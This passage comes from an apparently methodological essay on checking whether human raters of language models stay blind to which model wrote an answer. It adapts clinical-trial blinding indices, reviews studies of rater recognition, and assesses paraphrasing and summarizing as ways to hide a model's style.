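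Half the sum of the two Bang values measures how far raters' guesses depended on the true source, and half their difference measures how far raters leaned toward guessing "trained". Dependence was 0.33 and leaning was 0.18 in the first study, compared with 0.10 and 0.50 in the second. Part of the gap between the first study's Bang values, 0.50 and 0.15, may therefore reflect a general tendency to guess "trained", so the gap doesn't prove that the trained model's answers were easier to recognize.

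Acupuncture trials often produce this pattern. In one Chinese trial, all 42 patients who received real acupuncture believed it was real, as did 19 of the 21 who received a sham. Bang's index was 1 for the real acupuncture group, which looks like complete failure of blinding, and −0.81 for the sham group. The simple index was only 0.10. Petroff and colleagues count such trials as well blinded, because blinding should make patients' beliefs the same in both arms, whatever those beliefs are.

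That argument also applies to language models if raters believe that everything they read came from the trained version, since their expectation would then raise or lower both models' ratings alike. It is less reassuring when raters infer the source from quality, as in the second invented study, because any bonus they give to answers they think came from the trained model goes mostly to answers they already liked.

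### Guesses about pairs

In a pairwise comparison, a rater who identifies one answer has also identified the other, so one question per pair is enough. Raters guess which answer came from the preference-trained model by choosing "left", "right" or "don't know". The index is again the number of correct guesses minus the number of incorrect guesses, divided by the total number of pairs.

If nobody answers "don't know", this index equals 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the share of pairs in which raters guess correctly. Because 2*p* − 1 is the factor in the earlier formula for bias, a developer can put the index into that formula. With 120 correct guesses, 50 wrong ones and 30 "don't know" responses over 200 pairs, the index is 0.35. If half the raters expect the trained model to be better and that shifts their votes by 20 points, the bias is 0.35 × 0.5 × 20 = 3.5 points. This assumes that raters who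 answer "don't know" don't shift their votes.

Arms are still useful here if they group the pairs by position. A rater who always answers "left" scores 1 when the trained model's answer is on the left and −1 when it is on the right. A rater who always guesses that the answer she prefers came from the trained model is harder to detect. If she preferred its answer in 65% of pairs, she would score 0.30 without recognizing anything.

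In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) asked three doctors to compare a physician's reply with ChatGPT's for each of 70 questions about medicines and identify the source. The team had first removed sentences that revealed the chatbot as the source. The doctors identified ChatGPT's reply in 69, 70 and 70 pairs, giving indices of 0.97, 1 and 1. Krichevsky and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluators were unblinded in practice. ChatGPT's replies came from its 2023 version and were typically more than twice as long as the physicians', which probably made them easier to spot.

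### Many guesses from one rater

In a drug trial each patient usually makes one guess, whereas a rater of language models may make hundreds. Those guesses aren't independent, because a rater who takes bullet points as a sign of training will do so repeatedly. Treating the guesses as independent makes the index look more precise than it is.

In the first invented study, the standard interval for the base answers' index of 0.15 runs from 0.03 to 0.27. Suppose that only five raters made the 200 guesses, 40 each, and that a proportion ρ = 0.1 of the variation comes from differences between raters. A common correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of guesses per rater. Here that factor is 4.9, which widens the interval to −0.11 to 0.41, too wide to distinguish blind raters from raters who often know the source.

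Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence without consensus?*, used a fuller correction. Eight urologists read the same 60 research abstracts, 15 written by people and 45 by language models, and guessed "human", "AI" or "unsure" for each. The statistical model allowed for some reviewers being better guessers than others and some abstracts being easier to identify. Allowing for differences between abstracts matters whenever several people judge the same text, because one abstract with an obvious giveaway can produce eight correct guesses.

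An average over raters can also hide a single rater who recognizes the outputs. If one of five raters has a Bang index of 0.90 and the other four guess at random, the average is 0.18, which is below even the stricter cutoff, although an effectively unblinded rater cast a fifth of the votes. A developer should therefore compute the index separately for each rater, and for early and late batches.

### More than two sources or stages

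Bang's formula needs adjusting when a study includes answers from more than two sources, such as a base model, an SFT model, a preference-trained model and a later checkpoint. A rater who guesses at random among these four is right 25% of the time and wrong 75%, so the proportion correct minus the proportion incorrect is −0.50 even though the blinding is perfect. Subtracting chance accuracy from the rater's accuracy and dividing by (1 − chance accuracy) gives zero for random guessing, and with two sources this reduces to the original 2*p* − 1.

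Ozcan and Allaf (2026), in *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, calculated this figure, a form of the kappa statistic, for each of three orthodontists who had scored 312 unlabelled replies to patients by Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then guessed which model had written each of 30 replies, with "unsure" as an option, and were right 42%, 38% and 47% of the time. The chance-corrected figures were 0.13, 0.07 and 0.20, and Ozcan and Allaf concluded that the blinding had held.

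The team took chance to be 33%, but the three models did not contribute equal numbers of replies. The team had discarded 48 of Gemini's Turkish replies because they broke off early, which left 120 replies each from Claude and GPT-4o and 72 from Gemini. Always answering "Claude" would have been right about 38% of the time, so the evidence of recognition is even weaker than the corrected figures suggest. But there were at most 90 guesses, too few to rule out an accuracy of around 50%.

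A single blinding index for several sources can hide large differences between them. The counts that Hack and colleagues report give a Bang index of 0.24 for the human abstracts and −0.01 for the AI ones, and the latter is about what random guessing would give. By model, the AI index is 0.13 for GPT-5.5, 0.02 for Gemini 3 Flash and −0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The urologists usually mistook Claude's abstracts for human work, which offset their modest success in identifying GPT's.

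James's index can handle several arms at once, but it can hide differences in blinding between them. In a 1984 trial, coordinators guessed whether patients with alcoholism were taking a low dose of the drug disulfiram, a high dose, or only a vitamin. James's index was 0.56, which counts as successful blinding. When Muñoz Laguna and colleagues merged the two disulfiram groups, Bang's index was 0.43 for disulfiram and 0.03 for the vitamin. Two thirds of the patients were on disulfiram, so the coordinators had some reason to guess it more often, but the 0.43 still deserved attention.

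With training stages, the overall figure can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose raters always recognize a base model's answers but can only guess at chance between those of the SFT model and its preference-trained successor. Their accuracy over the three stages is 67%, and the corrected index is 0.50, which suggests that blinding failed badly. But blinding was perfect for the comparison between the SFT model and its successor, which is the one that measures the effect of preference training. A developer should calculate an index for each pair of stages that the study compares.

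### When to ask, and what asking does

Petroff and colleagues recommend asking patients to guess their treatment soon after they receive it, late enough for any unblinding to have happened but before the treatment has had time to work. Otherwise, patients who feel better may conclude that they received the drug. Evaluators of language models have no such interval, because raters see an answer's style and quality at the same time.

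Researchers can ask raters to guess the source after each rating or at the end. Asking each time records the guess while the impression is fresh, but after the first guess, raters know that the source matters and may start looking for clues. The order of the questions can also affect the ratings. Hack and colleagues' survey listed the question about authorship before those about quality and credibility, so the urologists may have committed themselves to a source before they rated the text.

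Ozcan and Allaf asked for guesses only after the scoring was over, so guessing could not influence the scores. But by then each orthodontist had read 312 replies and may have learned to recognize styles that were unfamiliar at the start. People who reread a text to work out its author probably also notice more than they did when judging its accuracy. Guesses at the end are therefore likely to overstate how much raters knew while scoring. For *The detectability paradox* (2026), nine medical experts scored the quality of medical reports in one task and guessed whether a person or a machine had written them in another. This also keeps the question out of the ratings, but it links guesses to scores less closely.

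A developer could test whether asking raters to guess the model alerts them and changes their votes. A randomly chosen half of the raters would guess after every rating, and the other half only at the end. If the preference-trained model's win rate differed between the halves, asking after every rating would have changed the votes. None of these studies made that comparison.

It is also useful to ask raters the reason for their guess. In *Dual‐Wavelength Laser Therapy for Painful Diabetic Peripheral Neuropathy*, a 2026 trial, patients guessed at weeks 3 and 7 whether their device was real and explained why. With raters' explanations, an analyst could distinguish a guess based on "it used three bullet points and offered more help" from one based on "it was the better answer". Such explanations call for some caution, since Petroff and colleagues found that patients sometimes described a hunch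 as definite information.

### What evaluations of language models report

Most evaluations only remove names. The review of healthcare evaluations by Tam and colleagues recommends that researchers hide the source and document how they did so, but not that they check whether it worked. *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool* (2026), a newer checklist for bias in studies of medical question answering, recommends that researchers describe how they verified the blinding, for instance by asking evaluators whether they could identify the AI's answer.

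In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 participants each spent about 60 hours comparing 620 answers by ten AI systems with expert reference answers. The team removed names and identifying data from the answers but reports no test of whether participants could still recognize the models.

The participants had good opportunities to recognize the systems. Before rating, each had put all 62 questions to all ten systems through their public websites and saved the replies. Most also used language models dozens of times a week. Participants rated Claude and Gemini far above the other eight systems, which scored nearly the same as one another. The gap could reflect the quality of the answers, but without participants' guesses about which system wrote each answer, nobody can tell how much their opinions of the brands contributed.

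Other teams mention recognition without measuring it. *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology* (2025) reports that no evaluator mentioned recognizing or suspecting a model. This is weak evidence if nobody asked them, because a doctor who thinks an answer sounds like ChatGPT has little reason to volunteer it. *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information* (2026) concedes that raters might have recognized a model by its style.

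Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, tested whether models answer questions about oral cancer better when software supplies passages from the medical guideline. Three surgeons scored the answers after a program had deleted the citations. In a check planned in advance, the surgeons then guessed which answers had drawn on the guideline, and 98.5% of their 1,498 guesses were right. Vollmer and colleagues declared that blinding had failed and based their causal conclusions on the software's logs and an automated judge instead.

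The study reports accuracy rather than an index, but half the answers had used the guideline, so the two Bang values must average about 0.97. Even if the surgeons had made all their mistakes in one arm, that arm's index would be about 0.94. An index adds little when accuracy is this high. It would add more to a result like Ozcan and Allaf's, where modest overall accuracy could mean that raters never recognized any model or that they usually recognized one of them.

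No published evaluation of a language model appears to report Bang's, James's or the simple index. The closest example from AI research is a 2023 American trial in which cardiologists reviewed initial interpretations by either a sonographer or an AI program. When they guessed the source, their nearly 3,500 responses gave Bang values of 0.07 and 0.09, only slightly better than chance.

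## Whether raters who guess the source rate differently

A blinding index measures how often raters identified which model wrote an answer, but not whether that changed their ratings. Researchers can test this by hiding the source, collecting ratings and guesses from the same people, and checking whether the two are related. Two 2025 studies did this with answers to mental health questions and got opposite results.

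### Two studies that recorded ratings and guesses

Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, gave 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists questions that people had posted on an advice website. Each question came with one answer by a therapist and one by ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. The researchers did not mention language models at the start. Participants rated both answers to three questions on statements such as "This response is clear". After finishing all the ratings, they saw the answers again and said how likely it was that an AI had written each one.

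Both groups rated the models' answers higher. For roughly 45% to 60% of the questions, they identified the source of both answers correctly, compared with 16% by chance. The 16% figure assumes that participants who guess use all five points of the agreement scale equally often, including the neutral one. But only about 10% of participants were unsure about one or both answers. Someone who tossed a coin for each answer would get both right 25% of the time, and someone who assumed that every question had one answer of each kind and guessed which was which would get both right 50% of the time. Participants probably did better than chance, but by less than the comparison with 16% suggests.

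The team then tested whether members of the public who could tell the sources apart rated the answers differently. Those who could had about 20% lower odds of favouring the model's answer more strongly, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.27). Given the standard error, the true difference could plausibly range from 46% lower odds to 19% higher.

The team concluded that whether participants liked an answer was largely independent of whether they identified its author. But the team analyzed whether participants guessed correctly, not which answer they believed came from an AI, so biases for and against chatbots could have cancelled out in the average.

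In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) analysed which source raters believed each reply came from. They showed 43 Swedish clinicians, nearly all psychologists, questions from a newspaper's advice column, each with the expert's published reply and one from GPT-4. The team gave the model 20 other columns to draw on and imitate, and removed telltale signs such as bullet points. The clinicians rated each reply from 1 to 5, guessed whether an expert or an AI had written it, and chose the one they preferred.

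The raters guessed the author correctly 45% of the time, which is no better than chance. Yet their ratings differed far more by believed author than by true author.

| Average rating (1–5) | Expert wrote it | AI wrote it | Rater believed an expert wrote it | Rater believed an AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific quality | 3.21 | 3.46 | 3.75 | 2.93 |
| Emotional empathy | 3.05 | 3.45 | 4.12 | 2.42 |
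| Cognitive empathy | 3.39 | 3.67 | 4.19 | 2.91 |
| Motivational empathy | 3.27 | 3.66 | 4.13 | 2.83 |

In 93.55% of cases, clinicians also preferred the reply they believed an expert had written. Franke Föyen and colleagues interpret these results as a bias in favour of experts.

### Did the guess or the rating come first?

The same results could appear without any bias, because raters can also infer the source from the quality of an answer. Two raters could each attribute the answer they prefer to the preference-trained model in 90 of 100 pairs, even if only one of them is biased.

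Suppose two raters both favor one model's answers and guess that it wrote them. The first recognizes the model's answers and picks them for that reason. The second picks the answers she finds clearer and then assumes that the better model wrote them. Recognition has biased only the first rater's votes, but the two raters' recorded votes and guesses could be identical.

The label experiments described earlier help show which explanation fits the Swedish clinicians better, because the researchers randomly assigned what people believed about the source. Reis and colleagues found that labeling medical advice "physician" rather than "AI" raised its rated empathy by 0.27 standard deviations. The Swedish clinicians rated replies they attributed to an expert about 1.9 standard deviations higher in emotional empathy than those they attributed to an AI, a gap seven times as large. In Zhu and colleagues'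 paired comparisons, raters chose the text marked "human" between 61% and 77% of the time, well below 94%.

Clinicians may care more than the general public about who gives psychological advice, which could explain part of the difference. But to explain all of it, their own guesses about the source of unlabeled replies would have to affect their ratings several times as much as a printed label does. More likely, many of them read a warm, perceptive reply and concluded that a person had written it.

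The pattern across the four ratings also fits the explanation that the clinicians used warmth as a clue to the author. Their beliefs about the author were much more closely associated with their ratings of emotional empathy than with their ratings of scientific quality, whereas Reis and colleagues' labels affected perceived empathy and reliability about equally.

Under either explanation, the comparison between GPT-4 and the experts was probably not much affected. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues point out that bias is often negligible when beliefs about treatment are unrelated to the true treatment. If the clinicians rated replies higher when they thought an expert had written them, GPT-4's replies benefited about as often as the experts' did. Whether the guess or the rating came first matters much more once guesses become accurate.

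### Sackett's objection

Clinical researchers have argued about this problem for decades. *Measuring the success of blinding in placebo-controlled trials* (Webster, Bishop and colleagues, 2021) recounts an example from David Sackett, a founder of evidence-based medicine, about a trial of aspirin and sulfinpyrazone for preventing strokes. The clinicians suspected that sulfinpyrazone was better, so they guessed that the patients who did well were taking it. Aspirin actually worked better, and most of the guesses were wrong.

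If the clinicians' hunch had been right, the same reasoning would have made most of their guesses correct. A blinding index would then have suggested that blinding had failed, although they had only guessed from how the patients fared and which treatment they favoured. Sackett considered such testing futile.

*Measuring the success of blinding in RCTs* (Sackett, 2007) cites two reviews in which only 2% and 8% of supposedly blinded trials had tested the blinding. Across three reviews, the tests indicated successful blinding half the time or less.

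From 2001, the CONSORT guideline for reporting trials included a request that researchers describe how they evaluated the success of blinding, if they did so. The CONSORT group dropped this request in the *CONSORT 2010 Statement*, citing a lack of evidence for the practice and doubts about the validity of such tests, and has not restored it. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites Sackett's argument that people often know by the end of a trial how the patient fared, so their guesses about the treatment may reflect the outcome. It still calls for complete reporting of any test that researchers run, including its limitations, and recommends reporting checks made before the trial.

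Webster and colleagues think the group gave up on testing too easily. They argue that wrong guesses can also bias a trial if they differ between the treatment groups, and that a test would reveal such a difference. This is true, but the difference may be a result of the treatment. If patients recover on aspirin and this changes their doctors' guesses, the difference in guesses cannot have caused the recovery.

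A good example is a trial of vitamin C for colds. The vitamin tasted sour and the placebo sweet, so some participants could tell what they were taking. Vitamin C seemed to work overall, but not among the participants who had remained blind. This doesn't prove that unblinding biased the results, because people whose colds ended quickly might have guessed "vitamin C" for that reason and so been counted as unblinded. The taste makes the bias explanation more convincing, because it gave people a way to recognize the vitamin that didn't depend on their recovery.

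*Successful Blinding or Wishful Thinking?*, a reanalysis of a manual therapy trial, lacks such an independent clue. Gevers‐Montoro, Muñoz Laguna and colleagues found markedly larger treatment effects among unblinded participants, but they caution that participants in the placebo group may have used how well they responded to judge which treatment they had received.

Trials of psychedelic drugs have revived the dispute because the drugs are easy to recognize. Critics worry that patients who know they received the drug improve because they expect to, and Szigeti and colleagues' simulations showed that expectation can make an inert drug look effective. Defenders can reply, as the statistician Stephen Senn argued about trials in general, that a drug that works should unblind people through its benefits.

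Asking for the guess early, as Petroff and colleagues recommend, would help here because a psychedelic starts to alter perception within hours, before anyone can judge whether a depression has lifted for good. In the psilocybin trial described earlier, the rater guessed on day 8, when some patients may already have improved, so the guesses could reflect either that improvement or recognition of the drug.

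### How much unblinded assessors shift results

Another approach is to ignore guesses and measure how a trial's results change when assessors know the treatment. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson et al., 2012) compared the results of blinded and unblinded assessors who had judged the same outcome in the same patients. It covered 21 trials with yes-or-no outcomes, most of them subjective.

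Their measure, the ratio of odds ratios, is the treatment's odds ratio according to the unblinded assessors divided by the odds ratio according to the blinded ones. A ratio below 1 means that the unblinded assessors saw a larger benefit. The average was 0.64, an exaggeration of 36%. Misclassifying a median of only 3% of patients per trial was enough to produce it.

A few changed verdicts can make an ineffective drug look effective. Suppose that 10 of 100 patients recover on the drug and 10 of 100 on the placebo. If an unblinded assessor changes six of the 200 verdicts, adding three recoveries on the drug and removing three on the placebo, the count becomes 13 recoveries against 7, and the odds of recovery look about twice as high on the drug.

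For outcomes measured on a scale, such as a symptom score, the same group compared assessors in 16 trials and found an exaggeration close to the 0.2 standard deviations mentioned earlier. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials* reports that this was 68% of the effect's size, with an uncertainty range of 14% to 230%.

MetaBLIND, a much larger project, found no such bias on average. Its paper, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2020), compared blinded with unblinded trials of the same treatment, using 1,153 trials in 142 meta-analyses. In the 46 meta-analyses with subjective outcomes judged by observers, the ratio was 1.01, and it did not clearly depend on how subjective the outcome was.

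The last column of the table shows the win rate that each ratio would give the model raters favour in a comparison of two equally good language models.

| Comparison | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) | Win rate between equal models |
|---|---|---|
| Same patients, 21 trials (Hróbjartsson and colleagues) | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) | 61% (51% to 70%) |
| Same patients, 83 trials pooled from three studies | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) | 54% (52% to 55%) |
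| Different trials (MetaBLIND) | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) | 50% (46% to 54%) |

The middle row's estimate of 0.86, from *The impact of blinding on trial results*, lies at the edge of MetaBLIND's interval, so the two results are compatible if the true bias is small. An exaggeration of 36% is much harder to reconcile with MetaBLIND.

Researchers may have used two assessors for the same patients because they feared bias, which would make those trials unrepresentative. MetaBLIND covers a broader range of trials, but trials that blind their assessors may differ from those that don't in size, quality or funding.

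Misclassification may also have hidden a difference. Moustgaard and colleagues counted trials with unclear blinding as unblinded, although they first wrote to the investigators if a trial was published after 1999. They also counted a placebo-controlled drug trial as fully blinded if its report called it "double blind". If assessors in many of the trials counted as blinded recognized the treatment, as the failed tests that Sackett cites suggest, MetaBLIND was partly comparing unblinded trials with each other. Moustgaard and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have missed a real effect and recommend that researchers keep using blinding.

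For language models, the design that uses the same patients is the better one to copy. It is easy to carry out because researchers can show the same stored answers to any number of raters, whereas a patient's condition changes between examinations.

### Separating belief from quality

Asking raters to guess the source before they rate limits how much the rating can influence the guess. A rater could read only the opening sentence of each answer, guess which came from the preference-trained model, and then read and rate the whole answers. An opening such as "Certainly!" is better evidence of who wrote the answer than of how good the advice is. But raters may recognize a model only later in the text, and an early guess can itself influence the rating. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* mentions testing the blinding before the trial begins. A separate panel could guess the sources then,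 which would show how recognizable the answers are without alerting the people who rate them.

Randomly giving outputs true or false source labels can show how much bias remains when outputs are unlabeled. If raters believe the labels, averaging the win rates under true and false labels cancels the labels' effects and gives the win rate that would result if raters had no belief about the source. Any difference between that average and the win rate without labels comes from raters' own guesses about the source.

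Both paired label experiments with human raters included the three groups needed, one without labels and two with them. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the unlabelled group chose the human text more often than the average of the labelled groups, by 0.6, 2.9 and 1.3 percentage points on the three tasks. In Haverals and Martin's data, the unlabelled group chose it 0.7 points less often. Sampling error alone is at least 1.4 points in Zhu and colleagues' figures, if they divided the judgments evenly. Labels shifted the same raters' choices by 16 to 19 points, so removing the labels seems to have removed most of the bias. The raters were mostly crowd workers judging older models, and people who recognize the models more easily might show a larger difference.

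The method fails if raters don't believe the false labels, because the labels then have too little effect and the calculation underestimates the bias. Raters are unlikely to believe, for example, that a finished assistant wrote the rambling answer about somebody's mother and her beans. The method should work better for comparing an SFT model with its preference-trained successor, because their answers are more alike.

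Results are ambiguous when an experiment uses no false labels. In two of the four experiments in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), about half the participants saw who had written each sympathetic reply and half did not. Both groups rated the AI's replies as more compassionate. If true labels don't change the ratings, raters may be indifferent to the source, or they may have recognized it without the labels.

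Instead of asking raters to guess the source, researchers can ask them beforehand whether they expect the preference-trained model to be better or worse. The answers can't have caused an expectation recorded before raters saw them. If raters guess correctly 70% of the time and the shift is 20 points, as in the earlier calculation, those who expect the trained model to be better would raise its win rate by 8 points, and those who expect it to be worse would lower it by 8.

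That 16-point gap could also reflect taste, since people who expect more from assistants may like bulleted answers. Researchers could rule this out by telling a random half of the raters that the training had improved the model and the other half that it had made the model worse, while leaving every answer unlabelled. Taste would then be the same in both groups on average, so a difference in win rates would have to come from raters recognizing the answers and acting on what they had been told. None of the studies described here did this.

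The researchers would need to check that raters believed the description, because a negative description of an AI did not lower expectations in one of the placebo studies discussed above. They would also have to tell the raters the truth afterwards. Detecting a 16-point gap four times out of five would take about 150 votes in each group. If raters recognized the trained model in only 60% of pairs, the gap would be 8 points and each group would need about 600 votes, or more if a few raters cast most of them.

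## Restoring blinding by rewriting or matching style

A developer whose raters keep recognizing the trained model can try to hide it by changing the answers. The mildest method is to ask both models to write plainly, and the strongest is to have another model summarize their answers. The style control that leaderboards use does not restore blinding, because it adjusts the votes after raters have read the unaltered text.

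### From plain text to a one-paragraph summary

Sun and colleagues tested most of these methods in their classifier experiments. To control length, they asked in every prompt for one paragraph of at most 100 words. To control format, they asked for plain text without bold, italics or lists. In other tests they altered the finished answers instead. They used a program to strip out punctuation and formatting, or had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each answer, translate it into Chinese or summarize it in one paragraph. The table shows the share of answers that a classifier traced to the right model.

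| Change to the answers | Five chat models (chance 20%) | Four smaller open models (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 96.3% |
| Prompt limiting length | not tested | 93.0% |
| Prompt asking for plain text | not tested | 91.4% |
| Punctuation and formatting stripped | 95.1% | 93.8% |
| Paraphrase | 91.4% | 92.2% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| Summary | 58.1% | 57.5% |

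The classifier's accuracy stayed above 90% even after translation replaced every English word, so much of what distinguishes these models must lie in what they include and how they arrange it. Only summarizing the text brought accuracy below 90%, and even then the classifier identified the right chat model almost three times as often as chance.

The prompts also changed how helpful the answers were. When the team asked ChatGPT what could replace Brie in a beef recipe, it normally listed five cheeses and described each one. With the 100-word limit, it fitted five cheeses into a paragraph. The plain-text request concerned only formatting, but the answer had just two sentences and named two cheeses. A rater would have a good reason to prefer the formatted answer, whoever wrote it, because it offered more substitutes.

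Stripping the formatting after a response is written keeps every word, though it can turn a recipe's numbered steps into a hard-to-follow paragraph. It may hide the identity of closely related models better than it did in Sun and colleagues' test. In Tian's experiments on models that take over a conversation, formatting accounted for 63% of the style that a cheaper model picked up from a larger model by the same company, compared with 23% for open models from other developers. That evidence is indirect, and nobody has run these tests on a model before and after preference training.

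### What an expert could learn

Sun and colleagues trained a new classifier on each kind of altered text. The 91.4% accuracy on paraphrases therefore shows what an expert could learn from 10,000 labelled paraphrases of each model's answers. An ordinary rater at best knows how the models usually write and has to recognize them from paraphrased answers.

Another experiment comes closer to that rater's position. Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023), in *A Ship of Theseus*, trained classifiers on original texts by people and six language models, then tested them on paraphrases. The best classifier's F1 score fell from 0.77 on the originals to 0.33 after ChatGPT paraphrased the texts once, and only to 0.29 after two more rounds. Random guessing among the seven sources would score about 0.14.

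The gap between 91.4% and 0.33 is only a rough guide because the two experiments used different models and texts. It suggests that knowing a model's usual style helps much less after a paraphrase, even though the paraphrase still contains enough information to identify the model. The expert readers described earlier caught nearly every paraphrased article, but they were looking for machine writing in general, and the paraphrases were themselves machine-written.

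### Readers of standardized problems

Golub, Liang and Siniscalchi (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, tested human readers on texts that a model had thoroughly rewritten. They collected game-theory problems that professors at five American universities had set for undergraduates, and had GPT-5 write others. Gemini 3.0 Pro then reduced every problem to a terse summary and wrote a new problem from the summary. The original solution still had to be correct for the new problem.

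The readers were 35 doctoral students in economics and 32 undergraduates who had taken a game-theory course. Each judged whether a person or GPT-5 had written each of 40 problems, and earned 50 cents for every correct answer. On average, they were right 50.9% of the time. The best reader scored 70% and the worst 30%, about the spread expected if all 67 had guessed at random.

The team also pooled all 2,680 judgments and compared them with randomly reassigned labels. Fewer than 2% of the random assignments matched the readers' accuracy (p = 0.014), so Golub and colleagues conclude that the readers could detect a difference as a group. This result looks fragile because random labels gave an average accuracy of 48.8%, not the 50% expected when half of each reader's problems are human. The average may be lower because the pooled set had 180 GPT-5 problems and only 90 human ones, while readers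 tended to answer "human". Against 50%, the readers' 50.9% is within one standard error of guessing.

Other results are better evidence that a difference remained. When readers saw a solution with each problem and felt at least moderately confident, they were right 53.4% of the time, about two standard errors above chance, although the team found that group by dividing the data in several ways. A simple classifier using nine measurements, such as the number of words and equations, was right for 67% to 70% of problems it had not seen. Solutions to the human problems had 2.27 words for every word of problem, compared with 1.66 for problems GPT-5 wrote with detailed instructions. One model had written all the solutions, so the difference came from the problems. Rewriting had removed the style but left a difference in content that most readers couldn't use to tell the problems apart.

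Every reader saw rewritten problems, so the study can't show how much the rewriting contributed. Perhaps the same students would have done no better with the originals.

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had a language model rewrite research proposals by experts and by an AI system in the same style. In a small check, expert judges then distinguished the two kinds with 50% accuracy. The 79 researchers who reviewed the proposals rated the AI's ideas more novel than the experts'. But hiding the source doesn't make a rating correct. In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out ideas of both kinds, after which scores fell significantly more for the AI's ideas than for the experts' on every measure.

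### The rewriter's own style

Paraphrasing replaces one style with another. Tripto and colleagues found that an authorship classifier mostly attributed ChatGPT's paraphrases to ChatGPT. The classifier's score fell by 57.1% when they counted the original writer as the author, but by only 6.9% when they counted ChatGPT. The paraphrases differed from the originals much more in style than in content, and most of the change occurred in the first round of paraphrasing.

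Rewriting both answers in the same style helps with blinding, but raters then judge the rewriter's prose, which can affect the results a great deal. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o mini rewrite a preference-trained Llama model's answers without changing or removing any factual claim. An LLM judge then compared them with a fixed rival's answers. Compressing the answers as far as possible lowered the model's score by 63%, and giving them an obnoxious, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered it by only 13%.

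If both answers go through the same rewriter, its effects may cancel. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, worked out when this happens for a related problem, measuring how much a reward model's score depends on a single quality of a text, such as its sentiment. When they asked GPT-4o to make a negative film review positive and change nothing else, it also corrected typing errors, so the change in score mixed the two effects. They therefore had GPT-4o make the rewritten review negative again and compared the two rewrites, since both now had the errors corrected.

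They proved that this gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. For a comparison of two language models, the corresponding assumptions would be:

- The rewriter makes the same kinds of unintended changes to both models' answers.
- Those changes raise or lower a rating by the same amount, whichever model wrote the answer.

Both assumptions would probably fail for a base model and its finished assistant. A rewriter given the rambling answer about cooked beans would tidy the story about somebody's mother and might drop the questions about rice and lentils. The assistant's bulleted answer would need little repair. The rewriter is usually preference-trained itself, so it would give the base model's answers some of the polish whose value the developer wanted to measure. The assumptions are more plausible for an SFT model and its preference-trained successor, whose answers need about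 the same amount of repair.

Asking the rewriter to sound human is a poor way to get a neutral style. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) had the small model Mistral 7B rewrite machine text three times to make it "more human, less robotic". The ratio of distinct verbs to all verbs rose from 0.77 to 0.92, further from the 0.57 of human texts. Some of that rise is probably due to length, because the rewritten texts averaged only 18 verbs and short texts repeat fewer words.

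### Changes of meaning

A paraphrase can keep the gist of an answer and still get a number wrong. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, checked 11 commercial "humanizers", tools that rewrite machine text so that detectors classify it as human. Their program extracted the numbers, dates, names and quoted passages from each source text and looked for them in the rewrite. Each tool changed or dropped at least one of these details in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Most of the changes were to words in quotation marks, many of them sample phrases, not actual quotations. Even when only numbers and names were counted, 10 of the 11 tools altered something in at least 20% of documents.

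These tools are designed to evade detection, so they are a poor guide to what a careful rewriter would do. An open model prompted to preserve every fact lost at most 2.8% of the numbers and 1.1% of the names, although it worked on different texts. Wang and colleagues also point out that the usual automatic check, comparing texts by embedding similarity, can miss such errors because one wrong figure barely changes the overall meaning, even though that figure may be the whole answer to a question about food safety or drug doses.

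Their program ignores the loss of a word such as "nearly", but a developer studying preference training needs to track it, because that training may change how much a model hedges. Rewriters that aim for neutrality sometimes remove hedges on purpose. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) used two strengths of rewriting on sentences from peer reviews. The milder instruction removed the first person, emphatic adjectives, hedges and formal openings, and asked for 12 to 25 words. The stronger one reduced each sentence to a bare observation of 12 to 18 words, so that a recommendation to add ablation experiments became a statement that the paper had none. The stronger instruction would also delete the advice to throw the beans out if in doubt.

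People have to read at least some of the rewrites to find lost content. In Tian's study, two annotators judged that between 6% and 18% of the paraphrases, depending on the type, had lost important content. In Si and colleagues' study, the first author compared every expert's proposal with its rewritten version.

Some tasks allow a stricter test of whether restyling preserved the content. In their experiments on LLM judges, Mahbub and Feng restyled computer code and accepted a new version only if it gave the same results as the original on every test case. The judges then recognized their own code less often and judged more accurately. Golub and colleagues used a similar safeguard, requiring that the old solution solve the new problem. There is no equivalent test for advice, stories or explanations.

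### A control with the same style

A developer could also give the comparison model the same style as the trained model, leaving the trained model's answers unchanged. Drug trials do something similar with an active placebo, a substance that imitates a drug's side effects without treating the illness. If the drug dries the mouth, the placebo does too, so nobody can tell from a dry mouth who received the drug. The ketamine trial used midazolam for this purpose, and the psilocybin trial used niacin.

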